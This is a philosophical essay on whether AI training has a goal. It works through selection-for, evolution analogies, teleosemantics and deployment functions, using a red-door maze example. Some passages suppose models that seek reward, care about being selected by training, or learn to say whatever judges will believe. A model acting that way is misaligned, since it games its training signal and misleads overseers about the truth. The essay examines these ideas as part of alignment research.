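1. If there is selection for T but not for T*, certain counterfactuals must be true, such as "if the two traits came apart, T would spread and T* would not".
2. These counterfactuals can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions or there are laws about selection-for.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
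4. There are no laws about selection-for.

It follows that there is never selection for T without selection for T*. This seems to go too far, because it would mean that hearts were no more selected for pumping blood than for making a noise. In replies to critics added to *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini said they had never denied that some traits cause fitness while others merely accompany those traits, or that scientists can find out which are which, at least case by case. They objected that the theory of natural selection provides no general way to draw the distinction.

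Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini agreed that if whisky with ice makes you tipsy, you can find out which ingredient is responsible by trying each without the other. Sober replied that this concession defeats their argument. Biologists run the same kind of test on genes that always occur together in the wild, disabling one, then the other, then both, and seeing how well the organisms do. The experimenters have minds, but the causal facts they discover don't depend on minds. Since selection for a trait just means that the trait causes success, anyone who accepts these causal facts must also accept facts about selection-for.

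Sober also rejects the claim that there are no laws. Suppose 60 males and 40 females produce 120 young. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average two offspring each and the females three. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, parents who produce daughters will therefore tend to have more grandchildren. If females outnumbered males, parents who produce sons would have the advantage. This is a simple case of Ronald Fisher's model of the sex ratio, and it supports counterfactuals without involving a mind. If the model is mathematics and not a law of nature, as someone might object, then the second premise is false, because something other than a law or a mind can support the counterfactuals.

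Fodor had already accepted something similar about a version of the sorting toy in which all the round marbles are red. He agreed that the toy selects for roundness, because square marbles can't fit through its holes. Sober (2008) pointed out in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* that this makes the mechanism a third possible basis for the counterfactuals, and that nature has plenty of mechanisms.

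The causal reply to Fodor is convincing, and it is even easier to apply to AI training, because engineers can read the code that assigns the reward, or change one thing and run the training again. But if the reply is right, a process without a mind can select for one result rather than another, so the fact that training selected for a result is no evidence that training aimed at it.

### Selection in the red-door maze

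We can also treat the red-door maze as a case of selection. Suppose a third of the agents go to doors, a third go to red things and a third wander. In these mazes, all the doors are red and nothing else is. The first two kinds sometimes get lost, so they average 0.9, while the wanderers find a door by chance often enough to average 0.3. After each round, agents leave copies in proportion to their scores.

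The average score in the first round is 0.7, so the share of door-seekers becomes (1/3) × 0.9/0.7, or about 0.43. The red-seekers get the same share, and the wanderers fall to 0.14.

| Round | Door-seekers | Red-seekers | Wanderers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After one | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After two | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

After five rounds, only about one agent in 500 is a wanderer, but there are still as many red-seekers as door-seekers. Price gives a formula that shows why. If w is an agent's score and x is some property that its copies inherit, selection changes the average of x by

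Δx̄ = Cov(w, x) / w̄.

Let x be 1 for door-seekers and 0 for all others. The average of w times x is 0.3, and the average of w times the average of x is 0.7 × 1/3, or about 0.233. The difference, 0.067, is the covariance. Dividing it by 0.7 gives 0.095, which is the increase in the door-seekers' share from 0.333 to 0.429. If we let x be 1 for red-seekers instead, every number in the calculation stays the same.

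Turner made this point about reward in 2022. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for whatever always goes with reward, such as reaching a goal, or reaching something red if the goal is the only red object. In Sober's terms, this is selection *of* these things. We could add a fourth group of agents that care only about reward and go to doors to get it. They would also average 0.9. Starting from equal shares, the three successful groups would each have 0.3 of the population after one round, and the wanderers would have 0.1. Selection therefore gives reward-seekers neither an advantage nor a disadvantage relative to door-seekers, so the argument does not show that training will avoid producing reward-seekers.

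Sober's causal test partly distinguishes reaching doors from reaching red things. If the reward code checks for doors, then reaching a door causes the reward and the colour of the door makes no difference. But this concerns what the agents reach rather than what they pursue. Going after red things also causes high scores in these mazes, because a red-seeker that stopped doing it would wander and average 0.3. Red-seeking therefore helps the agent, unlike the noise of the heart, which does nothing for the animal, although it helps only because the red things are doors. So there was selection for reaching doors and for both dispositions that led agents to them, door-seeking and red-seeking. Even if we know exactly which outcome earned the reward, we can't infer that a successful agent has that outcome as its goal.

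Selection does separate the two groups if their scores differ. Suppose one maze in ten has a blue door and a red object somewhere else. The red-seekers score zero in these mazes, so their average falls to 0.81. Door-seekers will outnumber red-seekers by nearly three to one after ten rounds, and by more than eight to one after twenty.

This is a simplified picture of training, because gradient descent starts with one network and keeps changing it, rather than choosing from a population of finished agents. It tends to end up in broad regions where the loss is fairly low. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* warns that talk of selection can wrongly suggest that training picks evenly among all the networks with a very low loss. Training is less likely to find a policy if a slightly clumsy version of it does terribly than if a slightly clumsy version does nearly as well as the finished one. Even if training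 nearly always produced red-seekers because their policy was easier to learn, that would hardly show that training was aiming at red things.

### Is fitness a target or a measure?

Some critics of the evolution analogy argue that humans cannot have missed evolution's target because fitness was never a target. Sotala imagines breeding moths for light wings. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a gene for light wings, 16 have two copies of a gene for dark wings, and 48 have one of each. The breeder keeps every moth that looks light enough. These are all 36 moths with two light genes, 8 with two dark genes and 36 with one of each. If each moth kept passes on 100 gene copies, there will be 5,400 copies of the light gene and 2,600 of the dark one. The original moths had 120 and 80 copies. Dividing the new counts by the old ones gives the light gene a fitness of 45 and the dark gene 32.5.

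The breeder was clearly selecting for light wings. The fitness figures show how strongly the breeder favoured them, but it would be strange to say that the breeder was trying to produce moths with high fitness, because any trait a breeder favours will have higher fitness as a result. Sotala adds that the calculation is the same if birds decide which moths survive.

In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Light-winged peppered moths were common in England until factories blackened the cities. Dark wings then became better camouflage, but light wings regained the advantage after the air became cleaner. Selection also does not reliably raise a population's average fitness. A bush that evolves a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water. But once they have all become trees, they shade each other and put so much energy into their trunks that they produce less fruit than the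 bushes did.

Sotala argues that humans still mostly pursue what evolution selected them to pursue, including food, sex and the care of children. Foragers limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by killing infants or letting them die. A person who has no children may care more about other things that evolution also selected people to want. Sotala tentatively concludes that if developers select for the same thing throughout training, the resulting goal should be more robust than the analogy with evolution suggests.

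The critic in the discussion replied that breeding and natural selection have different causal structures. A breeder could pick "light" or "dark" at random and then arrange for moths of that colour to reproduce. In the wild, the environment is set at random instead, and the colour changes because it helps moths survive and reproduce. Survival and reproduction therefore seem closer to what natural selection optimises than any particular colour does. This holds even when the favoured trait changes. Similarly, when a program learns Go by playing against itself, a tactic that beats weak opponents stops earning reward once they learn to counter it, but the program is still learning to win.

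The critic is right that reproduction explains a pattern we would miss if we looked only at colours. But something can explain a whole series of results without being their aim. Whoever wins an election gets the most votes, whatever the voters cared about that year, but it doesn't follow that the voters wanted to produce a large number of votes.

Natural selection is also hard to treat as an agent with a fixed goal, because the variants it favours don't always fit a single ranking. Sotala describes bacteria that can make a toxin and an antidote to it. A strain that makes both kills off strains that make neither. Once every survivor is immune, the toxin is a waste of energy, so a strain that makes only the antidote takes over. With no strain making the toxin, the antidote is a waste too, and strains that make neither take over again. Each strain beats one of the others and loses to the third,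 as in rock, paper, scissors, so we can't rank them from best to worst. Saying that selection always favours whatever reproduces best against the current competition only restates the definition of fitness.

Training on a fixed loss function meets this standard better, because the loss gives each set of parameters a score that doesn't depend on other sets. Training also separates two things that natural selection does not. The score that the code calculates is like the breeder's taste for light wings, while how strongly the updates reinforce a behaviour is like the fitness of the light gene. A model could learn about its own training and come to care about being the kind of model that training keeps. Being selected would then be one of its goals, but no part of the training procedure has that goal, so the model would not share it with the procedure.

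### Selection as a summary

A more radical view is that natural selection doesn't cause anything. *Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023) describes a dispute between causalists, who think that natural selection causes change in populations, and statisticalists, who think that it is only a statistical description of the combined effect of many individual lives. For statisticalists, the causes are all in those lives, as organisms grow, find food, mate and die. The paper sides with the statisticalists and looks for the source of natural purposes in the adaptive behaviour of organisms.

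If the statisticalists are right, natural selection is a statistical summary, like an average, and can't aim at anything. This conclusion doesn't automatically apply to gradient descent, because each update is a particular calculation that changes particular parameters, so it is clearly a cause. But a claim about millions of updates at once, such as "training selected for going to red things", may well be a statistical summary too.

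### Success by evolution's own measure

Others accept that evolution had something like a goal, but deny that humans are an example of failure. Jacob Cannell argues this in the forum post *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. (The "sharp left turn" is the feared moment when an AI system's abilities carry over to new situations but its good behaviour does not.) Cannell measures evolution's success roughly by the number of copies of a species' genes. By that measure, humans have done more than 10,000 times better than we would expect of a typical great ape species. Cannell also argues that if intelligent minds usually turned against reproduction, we might have found the ruins of earlier civilisations whose intelligence had led them to stop having children, but we know of none.

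Commenters objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows. Suppose a species reproduces by cloning, and a share p of the population carries a certain gene. Animals without the gene leave 1.2 − 0.4p surviving offspring on average, and carriers leave 0.1 more. When the gene is rare, carriers leave about 1.3 offspring and the others about 1.2. Because carriers always leave more offspring, the gene spreads until every animal has it. Each animal then leaves only 0.9 offspring, and the population shrinks by a tenth every generation. A gene with the opposite effects would die out, even though it would have made the species more numerous.

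Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and species, which tends to remove genes like this in the long run, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure. The critics thought selection between species was much too weak to matter here. They also objected that if we pick an impressive outcome and then say the search was for that outcome all along, no search could ever count as a failure.

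Soares and Cannell disagree partly because Soares was writing about what people want, whereas Cannell is counting people. A species can have a high score even if hardly any of its members want one. But it is also unclear which score counts as evolution's, and more biology probably won't settle that. The two sides could agree about every birth and death in the example and still disagree about whether the spread of the gene was a success. Training is different because somebody wrote the loss function, so we can look up which number the algorithm was lowering.

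### Genes and lifetimes

Quintin Pope makes another objection to the analogy between evolution and AI training in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* Evolution shapes genomes, and each brain then has to learn for itself. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in twenty years. When the person dies, most of what the brain has learned is lost, and evolution has taken about one step. Nobody trains AI systems by making billions of updates to a model, then discarding it and making one small change to its initial design.

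Pope therefore argues that modern humans are new learners who grew up in the modern environment, not like a model that finishes training in one environment and then moves to another. In terms of the maze, comparing our ancestors with us is more like comparing two agents that trained from scratch in different mazes, and it is not surprising if those agents end up with different goals. The analogy seems instead to be about a single agent that trains with red doors and then meets a blue one.

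This is a strong objection to using human history to estimate how badly a trained model will generalise. It weakens the simple counterexample less, because natural selection favoured genes that made more copies of themselves and still produced people who mostly want other things, however many layers of learning there were.

### A designer who wants fit humans

Suppose humans did have a designer, who lived 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have as many surviving descendants as possible. The designer gives them brains that can learn about the world and adds drives to guide the learning. Injuries hurt, sweet food tastes good to a hungry person, and new places make people curious. The designer tests a few humans on the savannah, adjusts their drives, and leaves them alone. The designer returns today and finds people drinking cola, exploring imaginary countries in video games, and taking drugs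 to suppress hunger, a drive meant to keep them alive.

These people could be exactly like us, but the process that produced them had a purpose, because their designer wanted descendants. By that standard, a drive that makes people drink cola until they are ill is a mistake. If natural selection had produced the same brains with the same drives, the people and their wants would be no different, but nobody would have made a mistake, because nobody would have been trying to do anything. We therefore can't tell from the product alone whether a result was aimed at.

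The designer also has abilities that natural selection lacks. A good designer would have considered what a sweet tooth might do if sugar ever became cheap. Natural selection could not respond to that possibility in advance, because it depends on differences in reproduction that have already happened. Once the problem appears, the designer can also recognise it as a problem and repair the drive. Natural selection might weaken the taste for sugar too, but only if people with less of it had more surviving children, and it would strengthen the taste if they had fewer.

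Like natural selection, gradient descent has no foresight, but it has something closer to a representation of its criterion. The code explicitly calculates the loss, and every update depends on the result, whereas nothing in nature calculates an animal's fitness before it breeds. Gradient descent also corrects errors, but only errors as the loss function measures them.

If the reward code for the maze checks for red pixels instead of doors, further training on the same mazes will never reveal the mistake. But an engineer who sees the agent walk past a blue door will notice that something is wrong, and can fix the code and train the agent again. Developers often make such corrections between training runs. The larger process that includes the developers is therefore much more like design, although the part that changes the parameters is not.

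## Does a history of training give a model a purpose?

Nobody designed the human heart, but biologists say it is for pumping blood, and doctors can tell when it is failing. So a thing can apparently have a purpose even if the process that produced it had no goal. If a history of natural selection can give a heart a purpose, a history of training might do the same for a neural network. The goal of training would then be the function that training gives the model, and we could find it by studying how the model was trained.

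Teleosemantics, a family of philosophical theories, extends this idea from organs to meanings. On these theories, an internal state, such as a perception or a belief, means whatever it has the function of tracking, and it gets that function from a history of selection or learning. If such a theory is right, training can determine both what a network is for and what its internal states are about.

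### What makes something a function

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that X has the function of doing Z if both Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. For example, hearts pump blood, and animals have hearts because pumping blood kept their ancestors alive.

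The formula counts too many things as functions. Suppose a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip conducts the current, and he keeps holding on because it does, so by the formula his grip would have the function of conducting electricity. Later philosophers, including Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, therefore required functions to come from a history of selection. On Neander's definition, roughly, an organ's function is whatever ancestral organs of that type did that helped their owners reproduce and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for such organs.

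On this view, an organ can have a function it cannot perform. A diseased pineal gland may secrete no melatonin, but secreting melatonin is still its function, because earlier pineal glands were selected for doing so. Functions can also change. A penguin's flippers evolved from wings but are no longer for flying, so some philosophers consider only recent selection. The function of a component in a language model could change in the same way, if pretraining produced the component for one reason and fine-tuning preserved it for another.

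Training differs from natural selection because gradient descent keeps adjusting one network and nothing reproduces. But many of these philosophers accept that learning can also confer functions, and Justin Garson has argued that a process need only retain some things rather than others, without copying them, to do so. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent always changes the weights (the network's parameters) in the direction of lower loss. They do not think this difference matters, which seems right, because a function of this kind depends on why something stayed, not on how it first appeared.

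### Room for error

Philosophers became interested in functions partly because simpler theories of meaning cannot explain mistakes. Suppose a state in your brain means whatever causes it. Cats usually cause this state, but then you glimpse crumpled paper blowing down the street, and the paper causes it too. On this theory, the state means "cat or crumpled paper", so you have made no mistake. If the state instead has the function of tracking cats, it has malfunctioned, as a heart does when it stops pumping.

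Abram Demski adopts a version of this view in the forum post *Teleosemantics!*, where a symbol means what somebody or something has optimised it to reflect. This explains why a map is about a town but the town is not about the map. The two correlate with each other, but the mapmaker changes the map to fit the town. Pretraining is also one-way, since gradient descent changes a model's predictions to fit the text.

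### What is the frog snapping at?

A frog will flick out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In the frog's natural habitat such things are usually flies. Some state in the frog's brain responds to them and sets off the tongue, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether this state is about flies, food or dark specks. Each answer counts different things as mistakes:

| What passes the frog | If the state is about flies | If it is about food | If it is about small, dark, moving things |
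|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A small edible beetle | Mistake | Correct | Correct |
| A bead on a thread | Mistake | Mistake | Correct |

Jerry Fodor doubted that selection could favour one of two traits that always go together, and he used the frog to argue that functions leave meaning undetermined. Sober's causal test can rule out mere accompaniments, such as the noise of the heart, but it does not help here because several properties of the fly contributed to the frog's success. The fly's looks triggered the frog's tongue, and its nutrients fed the frog. Neander gives a similar example in which a gene alters antelopes' haemoglobin so that they absorb more oxygen. This lets them live on higher ground, where they find richer pasture, stay healthier and have more young. Each step helps to explain why the gene spread.

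A teleosemantic theory therefore needs a rule for choosing one link in the chain. Millikan looks at what uses the state, here the frog's system for catching prey. That system helped frogs survive only when there was food where the tongue landed, so the state means "frog food". Neander looks at what produces the state. A frog's eyes and brain cannot detect nutrients, and evolution cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had, so the state is about something small, dark and moving. The frog can still make mistakes on Neander's account, as when a frog with certain kinds of brain damage tries to catch an experimenter's hand, or even its own legs.

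For Nicholas Shea, what counts as success for a behaviour depends on what stabilised it. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams (2025) explains that Shea allows three stabilising processes: natural selection, contribution to the individual's survival, and learning from feedback. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour. Frogs keep snapping at dark specks because the specks have tended to be flies, or at least nutritious, so a frog that catches a bead has failed.

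Both Millikan's rule and Neander's have a drawback. A diseased fly does a frog no good, and neither does a healthy fly if a crow is standing nearby. Critics say that on Millikan's rule the frog's state should therefore mean something like "uninfected food with no crow about", which is hard to believe. Neander's rule fits the way scientists explain vision, but it implies that the state is correct even when a frog fills its stomach with beads. The two rules may suit different questions, Neander's being about what the frog can detect and Millikan's about what the detecting is good for.

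### Back to the red-door maze

Suppose the agent from the red-door maze has an internal state that switches on when something red is in view and makes the agent walk towards it. The reward code checks for doors. On Millikan's rule, the state means "door ahead", because walking towards red things earned a reward only when the red thing was a door. Shea's rule similarly makes reaching a door the standard of success. On Neander's rule, the state means "red thing ahead", because colour is the only feature of doors the network has ever responded to.

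Now the agent walks past a blue door and up to a red object that is not a door. The state stays off for the blue door and switches on for the red object. Both responses are mistakes under Millikan's rule but not under Neander's.

The history of training shows something that the scores could not. The code returned 1 because the model reached a door, not because it reached something red. Reaching a blue door would therefore also fulfil the function. If the code had checked for red pixels instead, the function would be reaching red things, whatever the programmers had intended.

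However, when the agent reached a door, the code returned 1, and the update strengthened the computations that had brought the agent there. Each of these steps helps explain why the behaviour survived, so we could equally say that its function was to get reward. Biologists face the same choice, and they seldom describe an organ's function as producing offspring, because that would not distinguish a heart from a kidney. "Getting reward" is uninformative in the same way. That is a reason to describe the function differently, but it does not tell us what the agent is pursuing.

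Paul Pietroski invented the story of the kimu as an objection to Millikan, and it closely matches the maze. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy it, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's rule, the brain state means something like "fewer snorf this way". Pietroski thinks it is about red, and the kimu would run eagerly towards a red flag even if it were planted in a crowd of snorf.

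Millikan accepts this consequence and replies that a state can represent something that does not cause it. A tortoise can recognise food, although it cannot see that the food is nutritious. This is a fair defence of the theory as an account of meaning. But we can use Pietroski's description to predict where the kimu will go when the flag appears, and we can use "red" to predict where the agent will go in a new maze. The function explains why the agent has this habit.

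### What is a language model for?

Language models raise the same problem, except that their training scores them on text. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in minimising the loss. This is true of every useful part of the network, so it is about as informative as saying that a kidney's function is to raise fitness. Explaining how a particular part lowers the loss is more informative. For example, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that representing some physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook.

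Their best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. The probes identified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered this activity to match a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. So part of the network probably has the function of keeping track of the board, although training scored the model only on predicting the next move.

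In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from its ultimate functions. An ultimate function is something the model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. They ask whether a model that has only processed text can have ultimate functions directed at the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, cautiously, that pretraining alone can sometimes produce such functions. People can describe one situation in many ways, so tracking situations may be more efficient than memorising sentences. If there are 1,000 situations and 10,000 ways to describe each, a model could memorise ten million descriptions, or it could learn to track the 1,000 situations and how people describe them. They expect this only in limited domains such as Othello, which has fixed rules, a board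 of 64 squares and a definite answer to whether a move is legal, because most text is much messier.

They are more confident about fine-tuning on human preferences. If judges always choose the more accurate of two answers, and training makes the chosen answers more likely, then training strengthens internal states because they help the model get facts right. Those states then have the function of tracking the facts even if the model still makes many mistakes, just as the diseased gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even though it secretes none.

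Williams agrees about fine-tuning but is stricter about pretraining. Williams thinks it gives the whole model only the task of producing the most probable text, since a false continuation counts as correct if it matches the training text. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to produce the most probable text, because most people still write "Warsaw".

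A part of the model might nevertheless track the real capitals as a means to predicting text. A model imitating somebody who is bad at geography might start from the right answer and then move away from it. Alternatively, the model might use only statistics about which words occur together. To find out, Williams suggests changing the model's internal states to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves its performance more. The test would use countries that often appear in text with a city that is not the capital, such as Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos. For a model with no fine-tuning, better performance would have to mean more probable text, not truer answers. Williams criticises an existing experiment on how models represent city locations for judging two such models by whether their answers were true.

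Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that either pretraining or fine-tuning gives a model functions directed at the world. A model could learn to predict text in a sophisticated artificial language whose words referred to nothing, so successful prediction does not seem to require any connection to the world. Fine-tuning does introduce outside standards, but Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether a model has meaningful states, when pretraining produces most of what makes these models impressive.

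| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Weights function to lower the loss, and representing the world can be a means to that | Plays no special part in the argument |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Can produce world-directed functions in limited domains | Produces them directly, for example through judgements of accuracy |
| Williams | The model's task is probable text, though parts of it may track the world | The task can include giving true answers |
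| Grindrod | Produces no world-directed functions | Too marginal to supply them |

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having meaningful states are separate matters. The frog supports them, since it has meaningful states on any of these theories and is not very impressive. Grindrod's artificial language is not decisive either, because a function depends on a thing's actual history. Othello-GPT lowered its loss by tracking a board, and it makes no difference that some other model could have learned from strings with no game behind them. (Grindrod does think that a model's words can be meaningful, because they belong to a language that people already use.)

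The argument from fine-tuning has a different weakness, because judges reward what they believe. If the judges had not heard about Kraków, they would mark "Warsaw" as the accurate answer. When judges are well informed, the truth causes their beliefs and their beliefs cause the ratings, so again more than one link in the causal chain is a candidate for the model's function. Millikan's rule does not clearly favour the truth. The frog benefits only if the speck is food, but the model gets its high rating whenever the judge believes the answer, true or not. On that reading, the model's function would be to say what judges will believe, and Friedl and colleagues' "evaluation simulator" would be working properly.

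### Swampman and the lucky network

If functions depend on history, then an exact copy with no history has no functions. In one thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and the molecules happen to form a perfect duplicate of a living person. This duplicate, called Swampman, asks the way to the nearest coffee shop. But nothing selected his heart for pumping blood, and he has never learned anything about coffee. Standard teleosemantic theories imply that his heart has no function and that his question is not about coffee. Many philosophers reluctantly accept this.

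Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a language-model version. Before training, developers fill a network with random numbers. Suppose these numbers happen to match exactly the parameters of a model that has been pretrained and fine-tuned. This is possible, but if coin flips set every bit, the chance would be about one in 10^4,816 even for a tiny network with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each. The random network would answer every question as the trained one does. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, its answers would still have no intrinsic meaning, and nothing would make some of them successes and others failures. Even a little fine-tuning would begin to give its states functions.

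They also imagine a network that goes through only pretraining but, by luck, ends up with the same parameters as a fully trained model. It would have whatever functions pretraining can give it, but none that come from fine-tuning.

These networks have identical weights and behaviour, so no test of either could tell them apart. This is a problem if we want a model's function to be the goal it might share with training. An engineer deciding whether to release the trained network or its lucky twin would have no reason to prefer either, although only one of them has a purpose. Ramana, the philosopher Steve Petersen and the AI safety researcher John Wentworth discuss this problem in *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*. Ramana argues that evolution explains how something as unlikely as a heart came to exist, but that we still want to know what about the heart itself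 makes it a pump. A swamp heart, which is physically identical but formed by chance, has the same feature.

Demski reports in *Teleosemantics & Swampman* that the philosopher David Papineau takes the less demanding view that teleosemantics only has to be true of creatures that really exist. Similarly, "water is H₂O" is a claim about the stuff in our rivers, and imagining another liquid that looks and tastes the same does not refute it.

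### Two senses of "optimised"

Demski responds by distinguishing two senses of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if some optimising process produced it. It is structurally optimised if we can predict many of its features by assuming that they serve some purpose well. Swampman is structurally optimised but not historically optimised.

Both senses have drawbacks. Gas molecules move through so many arrangements that somewhere, for an instant, they will spell out "1+1=2". The historical sense lets us call this meaningless, but the structural sense doesn't, because assuming a purposeful message predicts the arrangement of that small patch of gas very well at that moment. Demski treats this as a choice between the senses and doesn't insist on either. A commenter whose objection prompted the post suggested another solution, which is to require a system that both produces and uses the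 message, as Swampman has and the gas lacks.

The maze agent has a different purpose in each of the two senses. Training optimised it for reaching doors, so that is its purpose in the historical sense. In the structural sense, its purpose is to reach red things, because that assumption better predicts the finished agent's behaviour, especially where there are blue doors. The structural sense is therefore close to what Hubinger and colleagues call a behavioural objective. It is more useful for forecasting, but it makes malfunction much harder to describe. If an agent heads efficiently for every red object, it succeeds at reaching red things, and its structure gives us no basis for calling this a failure to reach doors.

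### Purpose as a short description

Wentworth proposes a way to make the structural sense precise. Sometimes the shortest program that can generate an object has the form

argmax over x of objective(x), subject to constraints(x),

which means "find the x that scores highest on this objective while meeting these constraints". If such a program is much shorter than any other kind, Wentworth says, we can model the object well as the result of optimisation for that objective.

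Petersen tests the idea with an example about driftwood. Suppose somebody spends decades collecting pieces that happen to fit together into an almost solid sphere, and leaves them in a pile. Wentworth would say that the pile has the purpose of fitting together, even if the tide had brought the pieces there instead of a collector. If the pieces drift apart, the purpose gradually fades.

Suppose, for example, that there are twenty pieces. Knowing that they fit together saves 100 bits in describing their shapes, and stating the objective takes 30 bits, so the argmax description is 70 bits shorter than a plain list. If the twenty are scattered among others on the beach, making 1,000 pieces in all, picking them out takes about 138 more bits. The argmax description is then about 68 bits longer than a plain list, and the twenty pieces look like ordinary driftwood.

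Petersen likes the proposal but raises several difficulties. A rock is also easy to compress, and it has no purpose. Wentworth answers that compression alone is not enough, because the short program has to contain an argmax. But physicists can write many laws of nature as a principle of least action, which is itself an argmax, so everything might have a purpose. Wentworth therefore suggests taking physics as background knowledge and asking whether a further argmax would shorten the description. Petersen replies that purpose would then depend on what the person giving the description already knew. A being that could calculate the movement of every particle would not need the extra argmax, even to describe a human being.

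Wentworth's example of something that probably passes the test is a neural network trained to play Go. Rather than list every weight, we could give the network's size and the loss it was trained on, then add whatever random detail remained. This is plausible, but the problem from the original mazes remains. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" give the same scores there, so training on either produces the same weights. The two descriptions therefore compress the network equally well, apart from the length of the objective. If "red" takes fewer bits to state than "door", red will count as the purpose under the compression test, even if the programmers' code checked for doors.

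The program also describes how to obtain the weights, not what the network does with them. "The weights that do best at Go" might equally well describe a network that compares possible moves or one that has only a large stock of habits.

### From a function to a goal

A heart has a function but no goals. It doesn't represent blood, choose between ways of pumping it, or look for another way when an artery is blocked. As Ramana notes in the dialogue with Petersen and Wentworth, the products of an optimisation process need not have goals. Petersen distinguishes a hammer, whose function depends on what people want to do with it, from a living system, which benefits from what its own parts do. But benefiting in this way isn't enough to give something a goal, since a heart helps to keep itself alive without wanting to.

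Representing the world brings a system closer to having a goal. Grindrod points out that on Millikan's theory, a thing with a function has meaningful states only if it performs that function by using internal states that correspond to things outside it. Othello-GPT may do this, but a record of where the pieces are is more like a belief than a desire. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that desires also require stable dispositions to act. They look for such dispositions in how language models play games, and find the evidence suggestive but not decisive.

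Papineau's theory applies teleosemantics directly to desires, so that a desire is for whatever effect explains why selection favoured it. On this theory, any desire the maze agent has must be for doors, since training rewarded reaching them. When the agent walks up to a red object, it would want a door and be mistaken about where to find one. Its goal could hardly differ from its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that people may want sex and not babies, even if babies are the reason evolution favoured the desire.

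An agent that wants a door should also behave differently from one that wants something red. Suppose the agent gets close enough to the red object to see that it has no handle and leads nowhere, and there is a blue door beside it. If the agent wanted a door and had mistaken the red object for one, it should go to the blue door. If it stays where it is, "it wants doors" describes the agent poorly, even though it may correctly describe the agent's history.

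For the agent's function to be its goal, the agent would need an internal state that represents reaching a door and guides what it does. It would choose a route because the route leads to a door, and would change course if the route no longer did. It would also have to do this fairly consistently, including in mazes where red things and doors are in different places. Its training history doesn't guarantee any of this. The history isn't necessary either, because a network that got the right parameters by chance could do the same things without having any function.

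Such an agent's goal would match its function, but the agent would not have to hold the goal for that reason. It could go to doors without knowing it had been trained. Another agent might have the goal of fulfilling its function, whatever that turns out to be. This agent would need to know that it had been trained and to care what the training had selected for. Suppose both agents learned that the reward code had been checking for red pixels all along. The agent that wanted doors would have no reason to change its plans, but the other would start looking for red things.

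## Does the purpose come from the people who build and use the model?

A screwdriver is for driving screws because people make and use it for that. We can say this without knowing anything about natural selection or learning. People also make AI models for their own ends, so perhaps the models' purposes come from people too. The goal of training would then be whatever the designers were trying to achieve with it, and the training algorithm would only be their tool.

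### Functions from use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, develops a theory of this kind and proposes "deployment functions" as an alternative to etiological functions, which come from a thing's history of selection or learning. An AI system has a deployment function to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions therefore has that function, even if its makers trained it only to predict the next token.

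A component gets its function from the whole system, so if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F, then doing F is its function. Suppose part of the chatbot helps it answer questions by keeping track of each country's capital. If Poland moved its capital, as in Williams's example, and that part still registered Warsaw, it would misrepresent the facts, even though "Warsaw" remained the more probable word.

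The paper sets three requirements for a theory of function that is meant to explain what a model's internal states represent:

- The theory must be normative, which means that it must distinguish a part that is malfunctioning from one that merely does something else. The philosopher Robert Cummins defined a weaker kind of function, roughly whatever a part does that helps explain what the whole can do. That definition provides no standard for the part to fall short of.
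- It must allow for misrepresentation, as in the Warsaw example.
- It must suit the explanations that researchers want when they study the inside of a model. They usually want to predict failures, fix faults and build more useful models, so they judge a model by the tasks people use it for now.

Selected functions and deployment functions meet the first two requirements equally well. According to the paper, only deployment functions meet the third, because the role that training stabilised may differ from the model's current job.

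This is persuasive if an engineer wants to know why a chatbot gives wrong answers, but less so if the engineer wants to know how a model will fail in a new setting. For example, we have reason to expect an agent to have trouble with blue doors if we know that every door in training was red, but not if we know only that the agent is meant to find doors.

Deployment functions solve the problem of the lucky network, whose random parameters happen to match those of a trained model. If a company deploys both networks to answer questions, both have the function of answering questions. But deployment functions solve this problem because they don't depend on training, which also makes them a poor candidate for the goal of training. A company could buy a finished model and put it to a new use, which would give the model a new function without changing its parameters. If people supply the goal of training,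 the relevant intentions must be the ones they had while training the model.

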